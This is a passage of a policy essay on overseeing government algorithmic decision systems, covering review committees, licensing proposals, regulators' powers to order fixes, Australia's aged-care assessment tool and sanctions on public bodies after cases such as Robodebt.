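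NSW agencies now have to send the committee any system that the revised framework rates as high or critical risk. NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives the example of a public chatbot that helps people apply for services. The chatbot would also need a privacy assessment, legal and cybersecurity reviews, and accessibility checks.

Digital NSW's *AI Review Committee* page lists 12 members. The chair is Edward Santow, a law professor and former national Human Rights Commissioner. Most of the others come from universities, companies or consulting, but two are senior officials: the state's chief digital officer, who leads its digital strategy and investment, and the assistant police commissioner in charge of intelligence. Both know how government systems work in practice, but they also have an interest in some of the systems that may come before the committee,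 and it would be sensible for them to stand aside in those cases.

The committee cannot refuse a project, because its advice is not binding and agencies keep "full decision-making authority". Every project in the first year needed changes, which suggests that the committee found real problems, but this does not establish that an agency determined to go ahead would have made the changes. A simple improvement would be to publish each opinion with the agency's reply, so that ignoring the advice had political consequences.

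The national government copied the idea in June 2026. GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026) describes a body that gives non-binding advice on new AI uses before launch. The committee reviews uses with a high residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) and others that an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. An agency that rates its own safeguards highly can therefore avoid the committee, and Canada's scoring has the same weakness.

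### A public vote in San Francisco

In San Francisco, elected politicians decide whether city departments may use surveillance technology. Under a 2019 ordinance, a department must send the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, an impact report and a proposed policy before acquiring or using the technology. The policy states what the department will use the technology for, who may see the data and how long the department will keep them. The board holds a public hearing and votes. It is supposed to approve a policy only if the benefits outweigh the costs and the policy protects civil rights. Departments must report on approved technology every year.

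Unlike expert advice, a council vote can stop a project, and residents can attend the hearing and vote out supervisors who ignore them. But supervisors can't find a coding error by debating a policy document, so a vote works best after an assessor has reported. The ordinance was also written for surveillance, not for software that calculates benefits.

Voters weakened the ordinance in March 2024 by passing Proposition E. San Francisco's police may now use a new surveillance technology for up to a year before submitting a policy, and may keep using it afterwards unless the board of supervisors rejects the policy. Previously, they needed the board's approval before they could use it. By the time the board considers a policy now, officers may have come to depend on the technology.

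### The case for an independent gatekeeper

The most detailed argument for licensing government AI comes from Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol. In Britain, the government expected public bodies to control AI through their contracts with suppliers. *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, a University of Bristol briefing on his research, explains why that is likely to fail. Many buyers lack digital skills and rely on consultants, which creates other risks. Buyers also have a conflict of interest, because they work for organisations that want the system running. Even a skilled and neutral buyer would struggle to write a requirement for explainability into a contract, because there is no accepted way to measure it and purchasing rules limit how exactly a buyer can specify the technology.

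Orla Lynskey's Jotwell review of a later article by Sanchez-Graells describes two further problems. A purchasing team normally acts as its department's agent, so asking it to police the department reverses their relationship, especially if both report to the same managers. Official guidance is also vague, so the buyer falls back on industry standards or lets the supplier decide what a requirement such as fairness means, even though the supplier is the one that has to meet it. In *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Sanchez-Graells doubts that the standards and model contract clauses linked to the EU's AI Act will solve this.

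*External oversight and mandatory requirements for public sector digital technology adoption* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) proposes a new regulator, the AI in the Public Sector Authority. It would approve industry standards before public bodies could rely on them, and write its own where none was good enough. It would also license each use before launch, whether the agency had bought the system or built it. The licence is partly meant to counter "policy irresistibility", roughly the pull of a fashionable technology on people in government. The authority would check that the agency had the resources and management to run the system properly, and would keep checking after launch.

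Giving these tasks to existing regulators would be quicker, but Sanchez-Graells thinks it would keep oversight fragmented and carry over each regulator's habits. The new authority would need to be independent of ministers and industry, and to have enough technical skill not to depend on what suppliers tell it.

Sanchez-Graells answers objections by pointing out that most apply equally to public buyers, who are already supposed to do the same job. This is a good reply to defenders of the British approach, but it is less persuasive against other reforms. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, for instance, would require an impact assessment while a system is being designed or before an agency buys it, but would not make launch depend on a new regulator's permission. Their proposal would cost less and give courts and parliament an assessment to examine. It would probably not have stopped Robodebt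 by itself, because that scheme went ahead even though the department's lawyers had already put the main objection in writing.

### The case for presuming a system unlawful

*Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) argues that punishment after the event fails because court cases take years, regulators have fewer resources than the companies they supervise, and a large company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. It therefore proposes that a high-risk system be presumed unlawful until its provider proves otherwise. The provider would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory and suited to its purpose, and that its errors can be corrected. The public would see this justification or a summary of it.

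Malgieri and Pasquale also argue that a late ban can itself cause harm. In 2023 Italy's data-protection authority blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, and then ChatGPT, and many users who had come to rely on them were distressed. They think the authority was right to act, but a check before launch would have avoided the dilemma. The argument is stronger for government, where switching off a faulty benefits program may also stop correct payments if the agency has dismissed its caseworkers.

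A licence of this kind applies to a purpose as well as a program. Malgieri and Pasquale would let a government use facial recognition to find terrorists but not to find benefit cheats, a use they compare to "using a sledgehammer to kill a fly". An accuracy test could not distinguish the two uses, because the program might be equally accurate in both.

Regulators would still need to enforce standards after licensing, since a provider could get a licence and then lower its standards. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest licence renewals, continuing audits, and fees to fund the regulator, much as drug companies' fees help fund the US Food and Drug Administration. Fees make less sense for public agencies, because they would only move public money around and would make the licensing body's income depend on the agencies it judges. A budget set by parliament would be safer.

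Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the largest companies to keep the scheme manageable, and they mention a possible threshold of one million people using or affected by a system. Robodebt would have fallen below that threshold, since the higher count of its victims is 526,000. They accept that a small firm's product can also be very dangerous. They also admit that the grounds for refusing a licence and the cost of the scheme still have to be worked out. Those are large gaps, because agencies need to know what they must prove and parliaments need to know what they would be paying for.

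### Delay, capture and box-ticking

Requiring approval can delay a good system and leave people waiting. Suppose new software would save a department $300,000 a month and approval takes four months. The delay then costs $1.2 million. If one system in ten has a serious fault and the review would find and fix half of those faults, the review has a 5 per cent chance of preventing the harm. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, approval is worth the delay if a serious fault would cause more than $24 million in damage. A national benefits system could easily exceed that amount, given that people repaid about $751 million of unlawful Robodebt debts, but a parking permit system never would. Licensing is therefore worth having only for the highest risk tier.

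Licensing bodies also tend to be too cautious, since the public will blame them for a disaster they approved but rarely for a useful system they delayed. A deadline helps, but parliament has to decide what happens if the licensing body misses it. Automatic approval would reward an agency for sending in thousands of pages late, while automatic refusal would let the licensing body block a project by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise is to allow a limited trial that can't reduce anyone's payments. Assessors and standards also need to be ready before the rules take effect, and the European Union postponed its own rules partly because they were not.

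Capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. A single authority is easier to capture than hundreds of separate buyers, and one bad standard would affect every agency at once. In government, the pressure may come from ministers as much as from companies. A licensing body might well have approved Robodebt if the responsible minister could dismiss its head. It would help if the body published its reasons, its head served a fixed term, and outsiders had a right to challenge approvals, as well as agencies having a right to challenge refusals.

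Box-ticking is hardest to avoid when the licensing body sees only documents. The 30-minute self-assessment in New South Wales is adequate for sorting systems but could not establish that a system is lawful. A department can complete the whole form and still misstate the law, so the assessor has to run the program and read the statute.

### Why one approval is not enough

A licensing body could have correctly approved the automatic cancellation of jobseekers' payments when the scheme began in July 2018, because the statute then required the decision-maker to impose the penalty. The approval would have remained correct until April 2022, when parliament changed the statute's wording from "must" to "may".

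A rule requiring fresh approval only after a change to the software would have missed this. A four-year limit on licences would have caught it, but only by luck, because a licence issued in July 2018 would have expired in July 2022, three months after the amendment. If a major upgrade had led to a new licence in early 2022, that licence would have run until 2026, well after the department stopped the cancellations in July 2024. While the licence was valid, officials could have cited it in response to complaints, and a tribunal member might have been slower to doubt the program.

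The licence should therefore lapse if the relevant law changes and nobody confirms within a set time that the program still complies. It should also state the version of the program, the date of the statute and the cases that the assessor tested. A jobseeker's lawyer who read "tested against the Act as at 1 July 2018" would know to look for later amendments.

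## Powers to make an agency fix a system

Refusing a licence protects people from a faulty system before launch. Once thousands of people depend on a faulty system, they usually need it repaired, but the agency might not repair it when asked. In 2026 Australia's ombudsman investigated a program that decides how much home care older people get, but had no power to order changes to it.

### From asking questions to switching a system off

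Legal powers over a public agency range from a demand for documents to a court case.

| Power | Working example | What the agency can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Australia's Ombudsman Act 1976 | Keep using the system unchanged |
| Recommend changes | The same Act | Decline |
| Require a reply for publication | Coroners' reports in England and Wales | Reply that it will do nothing |
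| Order an outside report | UK data-protection law, as amended in 2025 | Wait for the report, then dispute it |
| Order changes by a date | Article 58 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law | Appeal |
| Suspend or withdraw the system | Article 58 again, and Article 79 of the EU's AI Act | Appeal, and perhaps carry on in the meantime |
| Go to court | Britain's equality commission, which can seek judicial review | Argue that it acted lawfully |

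An investigator needs the power to demand information before using any other power. But officials can still mislead an investigator who does not understand the system, as the Robodebt inquiry of 2017 showed. Article 77 of the EU's AI Act partly deals with this problem. It gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, access to the documents the Act requires for a high-risk system. If the documents do not settle whether the system has breached someone's rights, the body can ask the Act's market surveillance authority to organise technical tests.

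Most ombudsmen can only make recommendations. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a report on one man's complaint about his family's visas, explains how this works in Australia. If an agency has acted unlawfully, unreasonably or unjustly, the Ombudsman can recommend a remedy and ask the agency to say by a set date how it will respond. If the Ombudsman finds the response inadequate, they can take the matter to the prime minister and then to parliament, but they cannot compel the agency to act.

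A duty to reply makes it harder for an agency to ignore a recommendation quietly. In England and Wales, a coroner who finds a risk of further deaths must report it to whoever could reduce the risk. The recipient has 56 days to set out a plan with a timetable or explain why it will do nothing. The Chief Coroner usually publishes the report and the reply, so a missing reply is visible, although there is no fine for failing to answer.

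Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 strengthened the data-protection regulator's powers by letting it require an organisation, including a public body, to commission a report from an approved person on a subject the regulator specifies. The organisation nominates someone, and the regulator either approves the nominee or, if the nominee is unsuitable, chooses someone else. The organisation must pay for the report and help its author. This is better than an ordinary commissioned review because the regulator sets the questions and can reject a friendly consultant. But the agency still makes the first choice of assessor, which gives the assessor the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's pollution auditors had.

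The report can supply evidence for an order to fix a system, but it cannot compel the agency to do so. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a regulator can order an organisation to bring its use of personal data into line with the law, and can specify how and by when. In 2019 the British regulator used its national version of this power against HMRC, the tax authority, which had recorded callers' voices without valid consent in order to identify them. The regulator gave HMRC 28 days to delete the voice records of about five million people. HMRC could keep using voice identification for callers who had agreed to it, so an order can remove the unlawful part of a system without closing the rest.

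Article 58 also allows a temporary or permanent ban. In August 2020 Austria's regulator ordered the national employment service to stop using a statistical model that sorted jobseekers by their chances of finding work, unless it had a proper legal basis by the start of 2021. A court overturned the ban in December 2020, but three years later a higher court set aside that ruling and sent the case back. An appeal against a binding order can therefore leave a system's status uncertain for years.

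The GDPR covers personal data whatever kind of software processes it, so an agency cannot avoid an order by arguing that its debt formula is not AI. But the regulator can act only on a breach of data-protection law. That law requires public bodies to have a legal basis for using personal data, a requirement Robodebt might well have failed. The law is much less useful when a lawful formula gives people too little care.

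The AI Act's power to order fixes covers fewer systems but can take effect faster. Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority that finds a dangerous system in breach of the Act must require its supplier or user to correct or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If neither does so, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system itself. The short deadline suits a faulty product that a company can take off the market. A benefits agency could hardly rebuild and retest its software in three weeks, so it would probably have to withdraw it, leaving people to depend on whatever manual service remained. Most of the Act's high-risk rules are not yet in force, and they don't cover software that only follows written rules.

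### Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool would be outside the AI Act for that reason. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* describes it as "a rules-based algorithm", and HelloCare (2025) reported that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists it is not artificial intelligence.

The tool determines how much support an older person gets under Support at Home, a program that began in November 2025 and pays for help such as nursing and cleaning. An assessor visits or telephones the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, and another determines how urgently the person needs the support. Kathy Eagar, an aged-care researcher, told a Senate inquiry that a one-point difference on the tool's measure of daily functioning can move a person from $41,000 of support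 to $80,000 (Weisenberger, 2026, *algorithms make a decision where no human is accountable*). Eagar also says that only about a fifth of the tool's 622 questions affect the result.

Guidance from May 2025 allowed assessors to adjust the tool's result, but the government removed this power before the tool went live. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that the government did so without consulting providers or consumer groups. The aim was consistency, which matters because two assessors may judge the same person differently and a limited budget has to cover everyone. But a tool can consistently give similar people too little. This one combines 11 separate instruments, and Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that each has its own error rate and that no studies show how well the combined result predicts the services people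 need.

By mid-2026 people had asked for 989 reviews of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the previous arrangements. Liao gives these outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finalised by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
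| Not accounted for | 65 |

The department changed the decision in 22 per cent of all the finalised cases, and in 59 per cent of the 224 cases where it either upheld or changed the decision. Weisenberger gives 13 per cent, apparently from an earlier count. None of these percentages measures the tool's error rate, because the reviewed cases are not a random sample. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) adds that a review could take up to 90 days, and describes a 91-year-old man who died during the ten-month wait that the tool had assigned him.

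Egan (2026) reports in *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* that in February Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, asked the minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'". Politicians from several parties later signed a letter calling for human oversight. Liao counts 21 signatures and HelloCare more than 100, so they may be describing different letters. The opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to let assessors change the tool's results and to give people already assessed the right to a new assessment.

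The Commonwealth Ombudsman announced an investigation in April. *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement from MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, welcomed the investigation but shared other critics' fear that it would leave out the algorithm. The obvious alternative is the medical device regulator, which can keep unsafe products off the market. However, it told Weisenberger's publication that the tool was outside its remit because the tool determines funding, not treatment.

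While the Ombudsman was investigating, the government made several limited changes. On 3 June it created a priority route for people with motor neurone disease, which can worsen very quickly. Later that month it announced that assessors could reopen a finished assessment to correct a wrong or missing answer. If the corrected version gives a different result, the assessor's manager chooses between the two results. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that experts in the sector called this a "workaround". The change helps someone whose assessor typed the wrong number, but not someone whose answers are correct and whose funding is still plainly too low.

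In July, the government announced another route for those cases. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) explains that delegates, the clinicians who formally approve assessments, could refer a complex case to the department. They still could not change the result themselves.

### What the Ombudsman found and could not order

The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October 2026, almost a year after the tool went live. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the report found that the department had run the assessment system unreasonably and had not explained publicly how a person's answers lead to a result. It concluded that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent" (quoted in Weisenberger).

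The report covered the tool's design and secrecy as well as the handling of complaints, so it was less narrow than critics had feared in April. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's clinical results were right or establish how often they were wrong. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman could not yet say whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

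The department's evidence of testing was also weaker than it looked. It cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Testing the questions is different from testing the decisions, which may be why Liao reports that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout.

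The main recommendation was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department "noted" this without committing to any action, and pointed to the narrower route for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, 14 months after it removed the override. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of 2027, though an assessor could have done much of that work before launch.

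Complaints, publicity and political pressure changed the system without a binding order, but the changes helped some groups sooner than others. People with motor neurone disease had a national charity to speak for them, while people with unusual combinations of common illnesses did not. An order based on a test of the tool could have covered everyone affected by the same fault.

### What a good order contains

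Suppose a regulator with binding powers tests a home-care program and finds that it treats people who can walk only with another person's help as if they could walk alone. An order that tells the agency to make its mobility scores fairer would be almost impossible to enforce, because nobody could say for certain whether the agency had obeyed. The order needs to be more exact:

| Part | Too vague | Possible to enforce |
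|---|---|---|
| Fault | Make mobility scoring fairer | Stop scoring people who need another person's help to walk as independent |
| Deadline | Act as soon as practicable | Stop new cuts within 5 working days and install the repair within 60 days |
| Interim protection | Minimise harm | Cut nobody's care because of a mobility score until the program passes the retest |
| Retest | Confirm that the repair works | Let an assessor chosen by the regulator check 299 random cases of people who need such help, and find no errors |
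| Past decisions | Invite people to ask for a review | Rescore everyone assessed since launch and make up any shortfall |

The order has two deadlines because stopping the harm usually takes less time than repairing the program. Suppose the program has assessed 60,000 people and the fault costs 1,800 of them an average of $8,000 a year in care. Each month of delay then deprives them of $1.2 million of care altogether. If the 60,000 receive an average of $20,000 each a year, switching the whole program off would interrupt $100 million of care a month. It is far better to suspend only the cuts and let the payments continue.

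Interim protection needs its own legal authority. If a statute entitles people to whatever the program calculates, an agency may have no power to pay them more while it repairs the fault. The law that creates the regulator should therefore authorise temporary payments and specify whether the agency can recover them later, because people who are told they may have to repay the money will be afraid to spend it on care.

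Someone outside the agency should do the retest, because the agency's own tests missed the fault. There is an Australian precedent for ordering an outside review. In 2021 the national privacy regulator found that the federal police had broken the law by using Clearview AI, a facial recognition service. It ordered the police to have an independent assessor review how they judged the privacy risks of new technology, and to make the changes the assessor specified. For the home-care program, finding no errors in 299 cases would give the regulator 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such people still get the wrong mobility score. The assessor should also check some people without mobility problems, since a repair can break something else.

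Past decisions should be the easiest part to correct if the agency has kept every person's answers, because it can run the repaired program on them and compare the results. The order should therefore begin by forbidding the agency to delete the old version of the program, its records or its logs. This could conflict with an order under data-protection law to delete unlawfully held data, so the regulators should first agree on what evidence the affected people will need.

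Rescoring doesn't work if assessors never asked about help with walking, because the repaired program lacks the data it needs. The agency must then contact people who seem likely to have been affected. Some will have paid for care themselves, moved into a nursing home or died, so the order should specify what the agency owes them or their estates. It should also specify what happens to people who received too much because of the same fault. If the agency made an honest mistake, the fairest rule is usually to correct future payments after giving notice and not to recover past overpayments.

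Agencies have often been grudging about correcting mistakes voluntarily, as they were with the jobseekers whose payments were unlawfully cancelled. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Government agencies unfair and unreasonable in administering financial remedies* (March 2026) made five recommendations about how agencies compensate people for government mistakes. An order can remove much of an agency's discretion over compensation by setting a payment formula and a date by which the agency must publish how many people it has repaid.

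### When a court supervises the repair

A judge can do most of this too, and can keep a case open until the agency has finished. The US state of Idaho, for example, used a formula fitted statistically to past data to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When it cut some of those budgets in 2011 and 2012, the people affected sued, and the state at first refused to reveal the formula because it was a trade secret.

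A federal judge ordered the state to restore the budgets while the case continued, and later extended this protection to everyone in the same position. Disclosure of the formula showed that the state had discarded most of its historical records as unreliable and fitted the formula to the rest. In 2016 the judge ruled that the tool produced arbitrary results and that the state had denied people due process. In a 2017 settlement, the state agreed to develop a new tool, and the protection from cuts continued in the meantime.

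This case had several parts of a good order, including interim protection for people who had not sued. A judge can also call officials back to explain a missed deadline and can punish disobedience as contempt of court. But the case took five years to settle, and it needed lawyers willing to represent poor clients and experts able to analyse the formula. The judge could rule the old tool unlawful but was in no position to design a better one.

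A regulator could act sooner and leave the courts to deal with agencies that resist. Australia's constitution more or less requires this arrangement, because only courts can exercise the Commonwealth's judicial power. The privacy regulator, for example, can tell an agency what to do but has to ask a court to enforce the decision if the agency refuses. An assurance body's orders would have to work the same way.

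### Whether orders should bind a government

The usual objection to binding orders is that ministers answer to parliament for their departments, while an assessor does not answer to anyone elected. If an assessor orders an expensive repair, the minister has to cut something else to pay for it. Parliament can question the minister about the cuts, but the minister can truthfully reply that the assessor's order forced them.

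It is also hard to tell a fault from a policy. The aged-care department says that funding is limited and that a standard method shares it out fairly. An independent assessor who ordered a general human override would be changing how Australia rations home care, and giving one person more money might make another wait longer. Most aged-care assessors also work for organisations with government contracts, and some might find it hard to refuse an insistent family. A government could reasonably want a written reason for each override and an outside check on a random sample of them. Those records would also show where the tool was going wrong.

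Even a regulator with binding powers could not have restored assessors' ability to override the tool. Current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, EconoTimes reports, and a regulator can't order officials to exceed their legal powers. Only parliament or the minister could give assessors that authority, which is why the Ombudsman recommended legislation.

The third objection is that a regulator might switch off a payment system and leave people with nothing. This is a strong argument against a crude shutdown power, but it has little force against an order that stops the system from cutting payments but lets it keep making them. Full suspension suits systems that mainly take something away from people, such as a debt calculator. It may also suit systems that only advise officials who can do the work without them.

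The case for binding orders is that agencies often ignore recommendations or carry them out too late. How often depends on what is recommended. England's ombudsman for local government and social care reports that councils comply with more than 99 per cent of its recommendations. These mostly concern one person's complaint and call for an apology, a modest payment or a changed procedure, so refusing is rarely worth the bad publicity. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, makes larger demands. It typically finds that agencies have carried out about three quarters of its recommendations after four years. Four years is too long when software is stopping people's payments; the unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments, for example, lasted a little over two years.

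Rates like these also count a minor change to a manual the same as a rebuilt computer system, and they depend on who decides whether a recommendation has been carried out. Australia's ombudsman has at least followed up on recommendations. *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (Anderson, 2022) reviews what agencies did about them in the two years to June 2021. An assurance body should do the same, and give a separate figure for software changes and the number of days each took.

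Promises made after a scandal are not much more reliable. In 2023, the Australian government accepted, at least in principle, the Royal Commission's recommendations on Robodebt. Three years later, the Ombudsman found that the aged-care department had not complied with two of them. One was that agencies should tell people in plain language how software reached a decision and how to challenge it, and should publish their algorithms. The other was to create the proposed outside auditing body, which only the government as a whole could do. But the department could have published its algorithm, and it launched the tool without doing so.

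Binding orders seem justified for matters that involve no policy choice, such as a breach of the law, a program that departs from the agency's own rules, a missing test, or temporary protection while a fault is repaired. The agency should have a quick appeal to a court, and the protection should stay in force until the court decides. On policy questions, such as how much discretion a clinician should have, the assessor could publish a recommendation, and the minister would have to reply in parliament by a fixed date.

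Under that division, a regulator could have told the aged-care department in late 2025 to publish the algorithm in a form that others could run, and to have an independent team compare a random sample of its results with the judgement of experienced clinicians. If the team had found that the tool consistently gave some group too little, the regulator could have protected that group from cuts while the department fixed it. The minister would still have decided whether to restore the override, but with evidence about how often the tool was wrong.

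## Sanctions when the offender is a public body

An agency may hide a fault in its software or disobey an order to fix it. A company that did this could expect a fine, which would come out of its owners' profits, but a public agency would pay with public money and might have to cut the service used by the people it harmed.

Suppose a housing agency with a budget of $100 million wrongly stops 2,000 families' rent subsidies, and a regulator fines it $2 million. The money goes to the treasury, and the managers responsible keep their salaries. If the treasury tops up the agency's budget, the fine costs nobody anything. Otherwise the agency has 2 per cent less to spend and may employ fewer caseworkers, so the same families wait longer for their appeals.

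In its *Post-implementation review* (2024), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, reviewed its own approach to the public sector. Public bodies gave different accounts of how a fine would have affected their work. The Department for Work and Pensions said a fine would not have directly affected front-line services, because the law obliges it to pay benefits and the money would have had to come from somewhere. Another organisation said a fine would have stopped it investing in a victim support group.

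### Fines, exemptions and formal censure

Under Article 83(7) of the GDPR, each EU member state decides whether and how far its regulator may fine public bodies. Article 99(8) of the EU AI Act likewise lets each state decide the extent of such fines. A welfare department that breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems may therefore face a far smaller penalty than a company, which can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

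Countries have used this freedom in different ways. According to the ICO, 37 per cent of the regulators that apply the GDPR do not fine public authorities, 33 per cent impose reduced fines and 27 per cent fine them like anyone else. By 2023, regulators in 24 countries had issued 191 fines in the public and education sector worth just over €24 million, an average of about €126,000.

The AI Act also covers the EU's own institutions. *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties*, a guide by the law firm CMS, lists maximum fines of €1.5 million for prohibited uses of AI and €750,000 for other breaches. Under the text in the EU AI Act's *AI Act Documents*, the money goes to the EU's general budget and a fine must not affect the institution's effective operation, so a fine works mainly as a public rebuke.

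The Netherlands fines its public agencies. In December 2021 the Dutch data-protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully storing and using the nationality of people who applied for childcare benefit, including in a model that picked out risky applications. In April 2022 the regulator fined it another €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Both fines moved money from one part of the Dutch state to another, and they were small compared with the harm. The government had already promised at least €30,000 to each wronged parent, so the first fine equalled the minimum payment for about 92 parents. The cabinet had resigned over the benefits scandal in January 2021, before either fine.

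British workplace safety law applies to ministries, but Crown immunity protects them from prosecution. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces the law, can issue a Crown censure instead. This formally records that the evidence would have given a realistic prospect of conviction if the offender had not been part of the Crown. For example, the regulator censured the Ministry of Defence after three reservists died as a result of a special forces selection march in the Welsh mountains in 2013. The ministry paid no fine and got no criminal record. Individual civil servants and local councils do not have this immunity.

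A Crown censure is more serious than an ordinary critical report, because the regulator needs enough evidence for a prosecution. But no court tests that evidence, and a censure does not by itself force a ministry to change anything. An assurance body that used censures for software would also need an enforceable repair order.

### Britain's preference for reprimands

In June 2022 the ICO began a two-year trial of fining public bodies only for the most serious breaches. It would otherwise rely on warnings, enforcement notices and published reprimands, and work more closely with senior officials. The information commissioner explains in *Statement on the public sector approach* (Edwards, 2024) that the aim was to avoid punishing victims twice, first through the breach and then through smaller budgets for public services.

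The regulator issued 60 reprimands to public bodies during the trial, compared with 39 in the previous two years. It estimates that fines would have totalled £23.2 million under its old approach, instead of £1.2 million. These are some of the larger cases:

| Public body | What went wrong | Fine first proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department for Education | A third party used a database of learners' records commercially | £10,030,000 | Reprimand |
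| Police Service of Northern Ireland | A spreadsheet revealed details of its workforce | £5,600,000 | £750,000 fine |
| Hackney Council | Hackers reached and encrypted 440,000 files | £1,350,000 | Reprimand |
| Ministry of Defence | An email exposed the addresses of people eligible for an Afghan relocation scheme | £700,000 | £350,000 fine |
| Cabinet Office | It published the home addresses of people receiving honours | £500,000 | £50,000 fine |

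The estimate of £23.2 million is uncertain, because some of the proposed fines would probably have been reduced after the agencies responded. The education department's case accounts for 43 per cent of it. Only one of the 12 cases behind the estimate clearly involved software that affected decisions about people. NHS Blood and Transplant had released development code into its live system for matching organs, and five patients were not offered livers at the earliest opportunity. It received a reprimand instead of a proposed fine of about £750,000. The trial therefore provides mostly indirect evidence about automated decision-making (ADM).

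The evidence that reprimands changed behaviour is mixed. The ICO surveyed 22 data protection officers in central government, and ten said their departments had improved their procedures or introduced new ones because of the approach. After the regulator reprimanded the Department for Work and Pensions for failing to black out key information, seven of the ten departments that answered a survey changed their own processes. The Ministry of Defence said a reprimand over late replies to people's requests for their data had helped it get the resources to fix the problem. But another organisation had dealt with nearly everything in its reprimand before it arrived.

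Officers outside central government were more negative. Several found it harder to get money or attention for data protection once fines became less likely, and one avoided publicising the new policy so that staff would keep fearing a fine. The threat of a fine can therefore be useful inside an agency even if the agency never pays one. Another officer said it helped to know what the fine would have been, so the regulator could keep some of this effect by publishing that figure with every reprimand.

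The regulator's own economists carried out the review, which relied mostly on officials' accounts and had no comparison group. It is reasonable evidence that some departments pay attention to reprimands, but it does not show that reprimands work better than fines.

In November 2025 more than 70 campaign groups, academics and lawyers asked a parliamentary committee to hold an inquiry into the regulator. Their letter, Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner’s Performance* (2025), describes a "collapse in enforcement activity" and objects to the decision not to formally investigate a later leak of Afghans' data from the Ministry of Defence. The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen ‘collapse in enforcement activity,’ rights coalition says* reports that the group blames weak enforcement for an 11 per cent rise in reported breaches and an 8 per cent rise in complaints. The rise in reported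 breaches is hard to interpret because agencies report many of their own, and they may have become either more careless or more willing to admit mistakes.

The regulator has kept its approach but made the exceptions clearer. The ICO's *Public sector approach* (2025) lists discrimination or bias from automated decision-making among the harms that can justify a fine, and makes a fine more likely for an agency that has broken similar rules before. According to the ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025), the regulator can also take its concerns to parliament and its committees.

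### Money, permission and contracts

A legislature can put conditions on an agency's budget. For years the US Congress withheld money for modernising the tax authority's computers until the authority had submitted a spending plan and Congress's auditors had reviewed it. A parliament could release the money for a new benefits system in stages, after each independent test. It could also cut a department's budget by the amount the department expected to save through an unlawful system. That would have mattered in Robodebt, which was meant to save money. The cut would have to fall on new projects or administration, so that the department could not recover the money by cutting benefits.

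Another sanction is to take away an agency's permission to automate. Suppose a department conceals a fault in its debt software. For the next two years, officials would have to make every decision to raise a debt themselves, and the department could not launch a new system without outside approval. This affects managers' plans more than the people they serve, as long as payments continue automatically. It works badly if the agency no longer has enough staff to make the decisions, because cases would pile up.

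Financial penalties suit suppliers better than public bodies, because suppliers usually want to make a profit. A contract can allow the agency to withhold part of the price until the system passes an outcome audit, and require the supplier to pay for repairs and for contacting the people affected. Without such terms, the agency has to negotiate after something goes wrong. Deloitte refunded 22 per cent of the fee for its flawed review. But a supplier should not have to pay for a fault in the agency's instructions, and in Robodebt the department had asked for the averaging.

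Governments can also debar a supplier from new public contracts. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, ministers can put a company on a central debarment list. American federal debarments usually last no more than three years, and officials may impose them only to protect the government, not to punish the supplier. Debarment is a weak threat when the government depends on the company. Fujitsu supplied the faulty Horizon accounting system behind the wrongful convictions of hundreds of British sub-postmasters. In January 2024 it said it would stop bidding for new government work during the public inquiry, but it kept running important systems under existing contracts. An assessor that hides a fault is easier to exclude, because withdrawing its accreditation doesn't interrupt anyone's payments.

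### What followed Robodebt

A class action made the Australian government pay compensation for Robodebt, but the government paid no fine. Under the 2021 settlement, it refunded or cancelled the unlawful debts and paid a further $112 million, which also had to cover legal costs. That would be less than $260 each if divided equally among about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission then revealed internal documents, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million, or about $1,100 a person.

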